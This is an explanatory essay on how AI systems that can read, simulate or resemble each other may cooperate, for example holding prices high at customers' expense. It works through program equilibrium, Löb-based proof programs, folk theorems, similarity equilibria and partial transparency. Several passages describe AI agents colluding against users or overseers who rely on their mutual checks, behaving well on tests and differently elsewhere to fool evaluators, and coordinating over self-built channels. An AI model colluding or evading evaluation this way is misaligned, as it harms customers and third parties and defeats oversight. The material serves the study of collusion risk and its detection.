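# When AI systems that can read each other harm the people outside their dealings

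## What it means for AI systems to be legible to one another, and who counts as an outsider

AI systems are legible to one another when each can learn, before or during their dealings, how the others will act. Two pricing programs that can read each other's source code have some of this ability. So do two assistants that run on the same model, if both have that information, since each can predict the other by working out what it would do in the same position. People have only weak versions of this ability, based on reputation, contracts and facial expressions. Anyone who has a piece of software, by contrast, can copy, inspect and run it before relying on it. Some game theorists therefore hope that AI systems will be able to trust each other where people could not.

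Trust of this kind tends to benefit the systems that share it and those they act for, while other people may gain or lose. An outsider is a person or group affected by a dealing between AI systems but not party to it. Customers are outsiders to an understanding between two sellers, and pedestrians are outsiders to an arrangement between two self-driving cars. The term also covers a principal (the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts) when the agents hide their dealings from the principal. For example, a company is an outsider to a secret bargain between its own purchasing agent and a supplier's agent.

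### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two AI systems set prices for two competing sellers. Each system chooses a margin of either 1 (Low) or 2 (High) to add to the cost of every unit. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each when the margins match. In total they buy 12 units minus twice the lower margin, so they buy 10 units if either seller chooses Low and 8 if both choose High.

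| Margins chosen | First seller earns | Second seller earns | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Low | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| First Low, second High | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| First High, second Low | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Both High | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The customers' surplus is the most they would have paid minus what they pay. Nobody buys once the margin reaches 6, so the surplus is half of (6 − 1) × 10, or 25, at Low and half of (6 − 2) × 8, or 16, at High.

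Each seller earns more by charging Low, whatever the other does. If the other charges High, Low earns 10 instead of 8, and if the other charges Low, it earns 5 instead of 0. So both charge Low and earn 5 each, although each would earn 8 if both charged High. Game theorists call this pattern a Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story of two prisoners who face the same problem in choosing whether to confess or keep silent. They say that a seller "cooperates" by charging High and "defects" by charging Low.

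The customers have no move in this game. When the sellers go from Low to High, they gain 6 between them and the customers lose 9. Of that loss, 8 is a transfer to the sellers, because customers pay 1 more for each of the 8 units they still buy. The other 1 comes from the 2 units they no longer buy, on which the sellers also lose their old margin. The total value of the market to sellers and customers falls from 35 to 32.

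Promises alone will not get both sellers to charge High, because either could promise High and charge Low. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point out that more information about the payoffs would not help, since both players already know them. A conditional commitment does help. If one system binds itself to charge High exactly when the other does, the other gets 8 by charging High and 5 by charging Low, so it will charge High. For this to work, the other system must be able to see that the commitment is real.

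### Five ways to read another system

The most direct way for one AI system to understand another is to read its code. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values every dollar that anyone gives to fight global warming at 2 units, and every dollar it spends cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Acting independently, each cleans its streets and gets 30,000 units of value. If both gave to the climate, each would get 40,000, but a fund that cleaned its streets while the other gave would get 50,000. This is the same problem the sellers faced. When both funds run on open-source AI, the simplest remedy is for each to use a program that gives to the climate if the other fund's program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise cleans the streets. Neither fund gains by replacing only its own program, so the pair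 is what game theorists call a program equilibrium.

A system that cannot understand another system's code may still be able to run it. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one player can give another $10, which triples to $30 on the way. The receiver then decides how much to return. A giver that can simulate the receiver will do so before deciding whether to give the money. The receiver cannot tell whether it is in the simulation or the real game, so it has a reason to return some of the money.

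The source code of a large neural network reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on billions of learned numbers. Interpretability tools work on activations, the intermediate values that a network computes on its way to an answer. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of agents in committee discussions, some of which had instructions to collude. They then tested the classifiers on blackjack games in which agents passed information about the cards through public signals. On each of four open-weight models the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that every colluding run ranks above every honest one. Language models that read only the transcripts, with no examples of the signalling, could not tell the runs apart.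 The classifiers carried over only partly to agents that had started colluding without instructions. In this work an overseer reads the activations; a rival would need access to the other system's internals while it runs, which few firms would grant. Still, the result makes it plausible that one system could learn from another's activations what its messages conceal.

Commitments are a third route. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an agent binding itself to a course of action so that it either cannot back out or would be worse off if it did. The commitment is credible when others believe it. A commitment device is anything that binds the agent in a way others can verify. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, contracts, trusted hardware, and handing the decision to a third party as examples. Agents can also bind themselves step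 by step. In what Conitzer and Oesterheld call disarmament, players take turns removing options from their own programs, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing.

Two systems can also predict each other because they are alike, without anyone inspecting their code. Suppose both sellers use the same pricing model, and each has a similarity signal, meaning information on how alike its own decisions and the other's are. One system may then reason that its twin will make the same choice it does. The only possible outcomes would be High with High, worth 8, and Low with Low, worth 5, so it charges High. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory accepts it because choosing High is evidence that the twin chooses High too. Causal decision theory rejects it because one system's choice does not cause the other's. Hammond and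 colleagues note that developers derive many systems from a few base models, and that systems related in this way may find it easier to reason about one another.

Finally, records let one system judge another by its past behavior. Online marketplaces already depend on ratings, and Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that their reputations carry over from one dealing to the next. Dafoe and colleagues mention tamper-proof recordings from the sensors of self-driving cars. A record is weaker evidence than code, since an agent with a clean history may behave differently when more is at stake or after its owner updates it.

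### Why researchers recommend it

Dafoe and colleagues made the first general case for cooperative AI. They argued that research had concentrated on making single agents more intelligent and had paid too little attention to the ability of groups to solve shared problems. They distinguished this from alignment, which aims to make a machine do what its principal wants, because two obedient machines with different principals can still come into conflict. In one of their examples, a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and a second car would make room only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in its lane. They saw the same difficulty in disarmament and pandemic preparation. Drawing on political science, they held that cooperation between rational parties breaks down because the parties lack information or cannot make binding commitments, and legibility helps with both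 problems.

Conitzer and Oesterheld added an argument that good alignment is not enough. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent values the quality of the whole, plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower number, which they split if they tie. At 7 and 7 each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 alone gets 10. Undercutting the other agent is also worthwhile at every lower level, so the only stable outcome is 0 and 0, where each gets 2. The agents' goals never differ from the public's by more than 4 points, and finer steps in quality can make that gap arbitrarily small without changing the result.

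Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such systems by two tests: whether people want the agents to cooperate or to compete, and how far the agents' goals coincide. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together. Conflict covers agents with different goals that end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them at no cost to the others. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. Beneath these lie seven risk factors:

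- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, meaning abilities or goals that only the group has
- security weaknesses peculiar to groups of agents

They suggest mutual transparency and simulation, among other remedies, for a lack of trust, though they observed in 2025 that the idea of agents reading each other's code had no practical applications yet. They also call the power to commit "dual-use", because it can help agents avoid conflict but also help them collude when they are supposed to compete.

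### Cases in which outsiders gain

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's service example, as in the sellers' market, each agent can profit by undercutting the other by one step, and legibility could stop this. The public, like the sellers' customers, is not a player. If the two agents could read each other and hold each other to 7, the public would get a service of quality 7 instead of 0. Undercutting therefore harms the public in this example, whereas it protects the customers in the sellers' market.

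Two self-driving cars that know how the other will steer can avoid a crash, which also protects nearby pedestrians and other drivers. Hammond and colleagues ran a small simulation of what happens when cars lack that knowledge. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Forty scenes designed around conflicting rules can't show how often this would happen on real roads, but they do show how two systems that can't predict each other can harm an outsider, in this case the patient in the ambulance.

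The charitable funds are a mixed case. When they read each other's code and give to climate causes, people everywhere benefit a little, but the two towns lose their street cleaning. So whether outsiders gain or lose when two systems can read each other depends on what the systems do with their trust, and on whether the outsiders were benefiting from the lack of it, as the customers were.

Dafoe and colleagues warned that better cooperation can harm those it excludes, and gave the example of reputation systems on the dark web, which help criminals trust each other. They still hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate do more good than harm overall. They argued that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to others is a second-order effect. They also argued that gains in cooperation add up, unlike gains in the power to coerce, which tend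 to cancel out, and that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in both biology and history.

The first of these arguments is the weakest here, because a second-order effect can still be the larger one. In the sellers' market, the customers lose 9 while the sellers gain 6. The words "widely shared" matter a great deal. If the customers could bargain as well as the sellers do, they could offer the sellers 7 to stay at Low, which would leave the sellers 1 better off than at High and the customers 2 better off. The harm comes from giving only some of those affected the ability to bargain, and thousands of separate shoppers would find it hard to acquire that ability.

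### What "collusion" means

Researchers use the word "collusion" in at least three ways. Some require secrecy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration between AI agents that gets around the rules or aims of a system's designer and benefits the agents at the expense of others. Secrecy is a reasonable test while people are watching, because agents that mean harm then have to hide it, but it is a poor test for systems that can read each other. Two sellers could publish their pricing code for anyone to see and still charge customers the High price. The test is also hard to apply, because people can disagree about whether agents are hiding anything. They disagree, for example, about how much OpenAI's agents were hiding, if anything, when they coordinated attacks on a third party in 2026 over channels they had built themselves.

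Hammond and colleagues use the broadest definition, calling any unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. They acknowledge that the word usually implies secrecy and a loss to someone else, but they drop this narrower meaning partly because it is hard to say that a simple trading program intends anything, and partly because existing law may not cover what AI systems do. Their definition requires someone to decide which cooperation is unwanted, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists this "boundary problem" among the field's open challenges. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) start from a common definition in which several actors jointly depart from prescribed rules or norms to gain at the expense of others. This works where rules exist, but many dealings between AI systems have no written rules.

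A third usage defines collusion by harm to a victim. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) sets out a formal account for learning agents in games where each player sees only part of the situation. Under this account, agents collude against a victim when they jointly benefit at its expense. The definition doesn't require secrecy or intent, and one can check whether it is met by comparing payoffs. Taken alone, though, it is too broad. It would count as collusion two engineers pooling their ideas to build a better product that takes sales from a rival, or two monitoring systems together exposing a third system's break-in, which leaves that system worse off.

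From here on, collusion means cooperation between parties at the expense of someone they were meant to compete with, serve or check. The two sellers collude when they settle on High, even if they do so openly and no law forbids it, because they were meant to serve their customers by competing. The monitors do not collude, because exposing the break-in was their job. This definition brings back some of the boundary problem, since people can disagree about what a system was meant to do. It also excludes some cases in which outsiders lose. The two towns go without clean streets, but the funds have not colluded if they never owed the towns clean streets.

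## Programs that read each other: what game theory proves

The two sellers settle on Low because neither can be sure that the other will charge High. Game theorists have worked out what changes when each seller leaves the decision to a program that can read the other seller's program. In this setup, called a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the code of all the others and then picks an action. The game lasts one round, so no seller can punish another later. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in such games, but the theory is older and covers programs of any kind.

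### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file. This means one program can compare another program's file with other files, including its own. The two charitable funds relied on this when each used a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Later researchers call that program CliqueBot.

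Suppose both sellers submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both charge High and each earns 8. If one seller replaces its program with anything else, the texts no longer match and the rival charges Low. The seller can then earn at most 5. Replacing the program therefore lowers its earnings by at least 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium and Both High is stable in a single round.

The sellers need no contract for this, and no later round in which to retaliate, because the rival's program can detect a betrayal in the code and respond in the same round. The customers' surplus falls from 25 to 16. Being able to read each other's code adds this equilibrium but doesn't remove Both Low, since two programs that always charge Low are still best replies to each other.

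CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Andrew Critch, 2016) points out that adding one comment to a copy, which changes nothing about how it runs, makes the original defect against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of approved programs, but somebody would have to decide in advance which ones belong on it. This fragility is good for customers because the programs of two sellers who wrote their software separately would never match by accident. The programs would still match if both sellers installed the same file.

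### Programs that run each other

A program could instead run the other program and see what it does. If both try this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two copies meet and that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations runs for 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates and each level above copies the one below, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

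Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind treat two programs the same if the two act the same, even if their code differs. Separately written pricing systems could therefore reach the High price without sharing any code.

### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length. They call it DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

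Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it proves that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95 percent guessed that both would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a proof system can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, it can also prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both sellers charge High. Anyone who reads the two programs can see that if a short proof of this claim existed, both programs would find it and charge High, so the claim would be true. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both sellers charge High.

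The steps below show how this conclusion follows from what looks like no evidence at all. Let G be the sentence "If G has a proof, then both sellers charge High."

1. Suppose G has a proof. Checking that proof establishes that G has one, and combining this with G gives a proof that both sellers charge High.
2. Both programs are looking for such a proof. They would find it and charge High.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if G has a proof, then both sellers charge High. But that is G. So steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of G.
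4. Since G has a proof, both sellers charge High.

The self-reference in G replaces the endless chain of "I prove that you prove that I prove" that most people expect.

DUPOC is also safe to use. If the proof system proves only true things, DUPOC never charges High against a seller that charges Low. If one of two sellers using DUPOC switches to undercutting, the other can't prove that its rival will charge High, so it charges Low too, and the seller that switched earns 5 instead of 8. Two DUPOCs are therefore a program equilibrium, like two CliqueBots, but they don't need to be identical. Barasz and colleagues showed that versions of FairBot cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages or use different systems of logic. They also built a program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of an opponent that always cooperates. In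 the sellers' market, it would undercut a rival that charged High unconditionally.

DUPOC cooperates only with programs it can analyse, so a seller using it will charge the Low price against a rival with tangled code, even if that rival meant to charge High. Once some sellers use such programs, the others have a reason to make their own code easy for competitors to read. Critch and colleagues left open when a whole population would move this way. They also applied the idea to organisations. Two institutions could inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a self-fulfilling prediction that both will cooperate. The document would not be a contract and would add no enforcement, so an outsider looking for a promise between the two would not find one.

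CUPOD, the reverse of DUPOC, cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect. Two CUPODs both defect, even though CUPOD seems more trusting, because Löb's theorem now makes the pessimistic prediction come true. Two sellers who ran CUPOD would both charge Low, and their customers would keep the full 25. A small difference in what a program does when it has no proof can therefore determine whether the sellers or their customers lose out.

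Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a proof system in which the symbols for the two actions are interchangeable. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. CUPOD is DUPOC with the actions swapped, so the two must act in opposite ways. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must be the one that defects. A DUPOC seller would therefore take the whole market from a CUPOD seller and earn 10.

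Searching through every possible proof takes far too long to be practical. Critch and colleagues reply that programs could try likely proofs first. If the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate came first on the list, both would finish in a fraction of a second. Duclaux and colleagues, however, worked out what their programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running the searches.

### What the folk theorems leave out

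The High price is one case of a much more general result. Economists call a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable a "folk theorem". The first folk theorems were about games that the same players repeat. The range depends on each player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself when the others do their worst to it. In the sellers' market, the worst a rival can do is charge Low. The best reply is also Low, which earns 5, so each seller's security level is 5.

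Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games with any number of players. Any way of playing that gives every player at least its security level is the outcome of some program equilibrium. In his proof, all players submit the same program. It lists each player's agreed action and the punishment the others carry out if that player's text differs from theirs. The punishment holds the deviator to its security level, so no player gains by deviating.

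The commitment folk theorem extends this beyond software. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper that preceded their 2010 article on the theorem, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues allowed any device that picks a player's action after seeing the other player's device, such as a newspaper advertisement, a lawyer or a contract. Each device reacts to the other device and not to the other player's final action, because reacting to final actions can be circular. For example, if two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can decline to make one and play the original game. Kalai and colleagues proved that every finite two-player game has a single set of such devices for which every outcome that gives both players at least their security level is an equilibrium.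 These outcomes include lotteries that the players run together, which Tennenholtz's programs could not produce because they randomise separately.

A lottery gives the two sellers more options than High and Low. For instance, they could agree that both charge High with probability 5/8 and that the first seller undercuts the second with probability 3/8. The first would then earn 8.75 on average and the second 5, while the customers' surplus would average about 19.4. Under the theorem, this agreement is also stable.

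Kalai and colleagues give the example of a price war between two shops planning weekend advertisements for the same television. Each shop can post a price and a rule for responding to the other's price. The example represents the buyers only as a demand curve. Kalai and colleagues also mention the known result that a promise to match any competitor's price can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

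The theorem treats every passive outsider this way. With two sellers, it requires only that each seller get at least 5, and the customers' surplus does not affect this requirement. If moving to High cost the customers 900 instead of 9, with the sellers' profits unchanged, the same outcomes would be stable.

Counting the customers as a third player would not help them unless they could act. In Tennenholtz's version, they would have to receive at least their security level, which is the payoff they can guarantee themselves. If they have no move, that is the least the sellers can leave them, 16, which is what they get under Both High. If they had an alternative worth 20 to them, their security level would be at least 20, and an outcome that gave them 16 would not meet the requirement.

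The theorem shows which outcomes the players can enforce, but not which of these many equilibria they will reach, so they won't necessarily choose one that harms anybody. The highest quality is also stable in the service example, where two agents could each profit by undercutting the other and the public gains if they don't.

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, let players make their actions depend directly on the actions of others, and gave everyone the worst possible payoff if these conditions contradicted each other. With four or more players, every combination of actions can then be an equilibrium, including ones that leave a player below its security level. Bastianello and Ismail therefore added the requirement that no group of players should be able to gain by changing strategies together.

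### How often a betrayal must be answered

CliqueBot and DUPOC answer every betrayal. Systems that understand each other less well would miss some. Let d be the chance that the rival's program answers a betrayal by charging Low in the same round. A seller that undercuts then earns 10 with chance 1 − d and 5 with chance d, and a seller that keeps to High earns 8. High survives when

10(1 − d) + 5d ≤ 8.

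The left side is 10 − 5d, so d must be at least 0.4. This is the response threshold, the lowest chance of an answer at which keeping the agreement is at least as good as betraying it. In general, it equals the gain from an unanswered betrayal (here 10 − 8 = 2) divided by the betrayer's loss from an answer (here 10 − 5 = 5).

So the sellers do not need to understand each other perfectly, because the High price would hold even if each missed six betrayals in ten. Oesterheld's simulating program answers a betrayal whenever it does not cooperate outright, so it could cooperate outright up to 60 percent of the time and still make undercutting unprofitable.

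False alarms raise the threshold. Suppose that, with chance f, the rival sees a betrayal where there is none and charges Low against a loyal seller. The loyal seller then earns 8(1 − f) on average, and d must be at least 0.4 + 1.6f to keep the price up. If false alarms happen one time in ten, the threshold is 0.56. If they happen more than 37.5 percent of the time, the price cannot stay up even if the rival catches every betrayal.

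The threshold also rises with the number of sellers. If three sellers split the same market, each earns about 5.3 at High, while one that undercuts the others still earns 10. The threshold is then 0.7 if both rivals respond together, and about 0.93 with ten sellers. An agreement among many sellers therefore needs much better information than an agreement between two.

### A single number instead of the code

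Sellers who cannot read each other's code may still know how alike they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied players who each submit a rule for choosing an action based on one number, which measures how much the two players' rules differ. The simplest rule is to cooperate if the number is at most some cutoff and to defect otherwise.

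In the main example, the number is the gap between the two cutoffs plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each seller. Suppose both sellers choose a cutoff of 1. The gap is 0, so the number never exceeds 1 and both charge High. If one seller lowers its cutoff to 0.5 in order to charge Low, the gap grows to 0.5. The rival's number now exceeds 1 half of the time, and when it does, the rival charges Low too. The undercutter earns 10 or 5 with equal chance, an average of 7.5, which is less than the 8 it earns when both charge High. No other cutoff earns it more than 8 either, because lowering its cutoff also makes a seller less similar to its rival, and the rival is then more likely to charge Low.

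They also proved a folk theorem. For every outcome that gives both players at least their security level, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium, so revealing one number can support as many outcomes as revealing the full code. But the proof uses a measure designed for the chosen outcome, which is 0 if both players use the agreed rules and 1 otherwise, and somebody would have to supply it. With more natural measures, fewer outcomes can be equilibria. In symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does, the best equilibrium is then unique and treats both players equally. The sellers' market is not such a game, because switching from High to Low gains a seller 2 if the other charges High and 5 if the other charges Low.

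Having the number was not enough to make learning systems cooperate. When Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained two randomly initialised policies against each other, the policies usually ended up defecting. They cooperated partly when the researchers had first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves.

In all of these models one player responds to something about the other, which evidential reasoning doesn't require. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses evidential reasoning to define a "similarity equilibrium". Each player assumes that if it changes its action, the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current action. The players are in equilibrium if, on that assumption, neither expects to gain by changing its action. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes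 the other's action as fixed. When b is 1, each player assumes the other will always make the same change, as an exact copy would.

Suppose both sellers charge High and one considers switching to Low. It expects 5 if its twin switches too and 10 if its twin stays, so High is an equilibrium when 5b + 10(1 − b) ≤ 8. This is the earlier inequality with b in place of d, so the threshold is again 0.4. But d is the chance that a rival sees a betrayal and responds to it, while b is the chance that a twin makes the same choice for the same reasons, without responding to anything. Someone who accepts causal decision theory would therefore reject the calculation with b and charge Low whatever its value.

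The similarity equilibrium can also remove the outcome that customers prefer. Suppose both sellers charge Low and one considers High. It earns 8 if its twin switches too and 0 otherwise, so Low is stable only while 8b ≤ 5, or b ≤ 0.625. Between 0.4 and 0.625 both prices are equilibria, and above 0.625 only High is. Kundu and colleagues proved that exact copies in any symmetric game must settle on the shared strategy that is best for the players. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 0.5. Their theorems count welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs, so these results also leave out the customers' 9. The researchers do warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

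They offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models seem to reason, and do not insist that ideally rational agents would follow it. Some games have no such equilibrium for some values of b between 0 and 1.

### Seeing part of the other program

Most systems will have more information about each other than a single number but less than the full code. For example, one system may be able to send the other test questions or identify its model family. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this middle ground, which they call partial transparency. They were considering AI agents assigned to check on each other, where "cooperation" means that both keep quiet and the person relying on the checks loses.

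In this model, each player picks a program from a fixed library. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program in the library, and it depends on which program the opponent really is. Under full transparency, the belief gives the opponent's actual program a probability of 1. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so the game is equivalent to the original one. A program runs its usual test on every candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set threshold, called its caution. With a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80 percent probability, according to its belief, that the opponent passes the test. The program can now be exploited, because the real opponent may be one that fails.

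One theorem in the paper identifies when such information makes no difference. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. If both players have them and neither randomises, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, which for the two sellers means only Both Low. A seller that swaps its program to undercut keeps the whole gain, because the other seller can't see the swap and so doesn't change its price. In terms of the response threshold, d is 0.

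The theorem implies that what the systems reveal matters more than how much they reveal. Two sellers could publish thousands of facts about their software without endangering customers if none of those facts bore on the price they would actually set. Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If a rival can only observe a program on test inputs, the program can cooperate on those and undercut the rival on all others. Testing discourages this only if the program cannot tell the tests from real dealings. An AI system that can tell them apart could fool its evaluators, but the same ability would make it harder for the system to collude.

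To see what happens when the information does matter, they used a library of eight programs.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
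| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| DUPOC | Cooperates only if it proves that the opponent will cooperate |
| CUPOD | Defects only if it proves that the opponent will defect |

Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player lost 1. Under full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups, with mutual cooperation always, never, or 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DUPOC at least one time in nine, and no other program was essential.

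Duclaux and colleagues then asked which equilibrium a population would reach if programs that earned more became more common. They started 1,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation, even though defection was also an equilibrium. This partly answers the worry that folk theorems allow so many outcomes that they predict nothing.

They measured partial transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 removes about 1.4 bits. They varied what the programs could see using two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals made it hard for a program to tell apart opponents that act alike, while syntactic signals did the same for opponents whose code looks alike. The table gives the lowest transparency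 at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift from defection to cooperation was abrupt. At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Programs set to require certainty needed full transparency to collude, while those set to accept even odds colluded with very little information.

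An overseer watching for a gradual rise in collusion would get little warning from a system like this. But some of the abruptness probably comes from the design. All the programs in a run share one level of caution, and with only eight of them, a small change in beliefs can push several past the threshold at once. A market of varied systems might change more gradually.

These transparency thresholds are also different from response thresholds, so a transparency of 0.48 does not mean that an opponent answers 48 percent of betrayals. With the payoffs in this experiment, the response threshold is one third at every level of caution, while the transparency needed ranges from 0.07 to 1. How much a system must know before it can reliably answer a betrayal depends on which programs it might face and which of them it confuses.

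The experiment has two players, and its payoffs include no outsider, so it shows when agents can sustain an agreement but not what harm the agreement does to anyone else. The library of programs is small, and the results depend on which programs it contains. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one that defects only against DUPOC and one that defects only against CUPOD, the share of populations that reached full cooperation under full transparency fell from 100 to 97.5 percent.

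Some of the results also depend on an assumption about an open question in logic. Occasionally a program can predict its opponent only by proving that the opponent's own search for a proof will fail, and nobody knows how long such a proof has to be. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it would be too long for the program to find, which determines how DUPOC plays against DBot and EBot. With the opposite assumption, about 96 percent of populations still reached full cooperation under full transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold. For the more cautious programs, full cooperation also became possible in separate bands of low transparency, with gaps above them where it was not. An overseer who reduced what such programs could see about each other might then move them out of a gap and into a band where they could collude.

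## Repeated dealings: how faster detection helps cartels, and when more information hurts them

Programs that read each other can respond to a betrayal in the same round. Cartels without such programs rely on repeated dealings, in which a seller that undercuts its rivals today can expect them to retaliate later.

Suppose the two sellers set their margins every week, and each charges High until the other charges Low, then charges Low forever. A seller that keeps to this rule earns 8 a week. A seller that undercuts earns 10 a week until its rival reacts, and 5 a week after that. Which is better depends on L, the number of rounds in which the undercutter profits before the retaliation starts, and on the discount factor, δ, which is what a unit of profit one round from now is worth today. The discount factor is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the market may not last.

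If each round counts at its present value, the undercutter's average earnings are 10(1 − δ^L) + 5δ^L. High survives when this is no more than 8:

10(1 − δ^L) + 5δ^L ≤ 8, so δ^L ≥ 0.4.

This is the inequality that gave the response threshold, with δ^L in place of d. A certain but delayed response therefore deters a seller as much as an immediate response that comes with probability δ^L.

| Rounds before retaliation (L) | Lowest δ at which High survives |
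|---|---|
| 0 | any |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | about 0.80 |
| 10 | about 0.91 |

Code reading is the case L = 0. Since δ^0 is 1, the condition holds however little the sellers care about the future. Reading each other's code can therefore hold AI agents to an agreement even if they exist only for a single job and have no later rounds in which to face retaliation.

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the condition for any market in which identical firms gain by cheating on each other. They also consider betrayals that are detected immediately with probability p and otherwise never. In the sellers' market, δ must then be at least 2/(2 + 3p), which is 0.57 if p is one half and 0.87 if p is one tenth. A one-tenth chance of detection was far too low to protect the High price in a single round, but in repeated dealings any chance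 above zero can protect it if the sellers are patient enough, because each betrayal puts all their future profits at risk.

### Secret price cuts and price wars

With only two sellers, retaliation has to be delayed very long to break the agreement. A seller that discounts profit by 10 percent a year would still keep to High even if retaliation took more than eight years. With ten sellers, the limit is about eight months. In the example's simple market, nobody could hide a betrayal for even a week, because the betrayed seller would lose all its customers. Real sellers, though, lose a few customers at a time and often can't tell why.

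Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated detecting secret price cuts as the central problem of cartels. Any member that can cut its price secretly gains by doing so, so an agreement lasts only if the others can detect the cuts. Because they seldom see the prices, they have to infer the cuts from customers moving between sellers.

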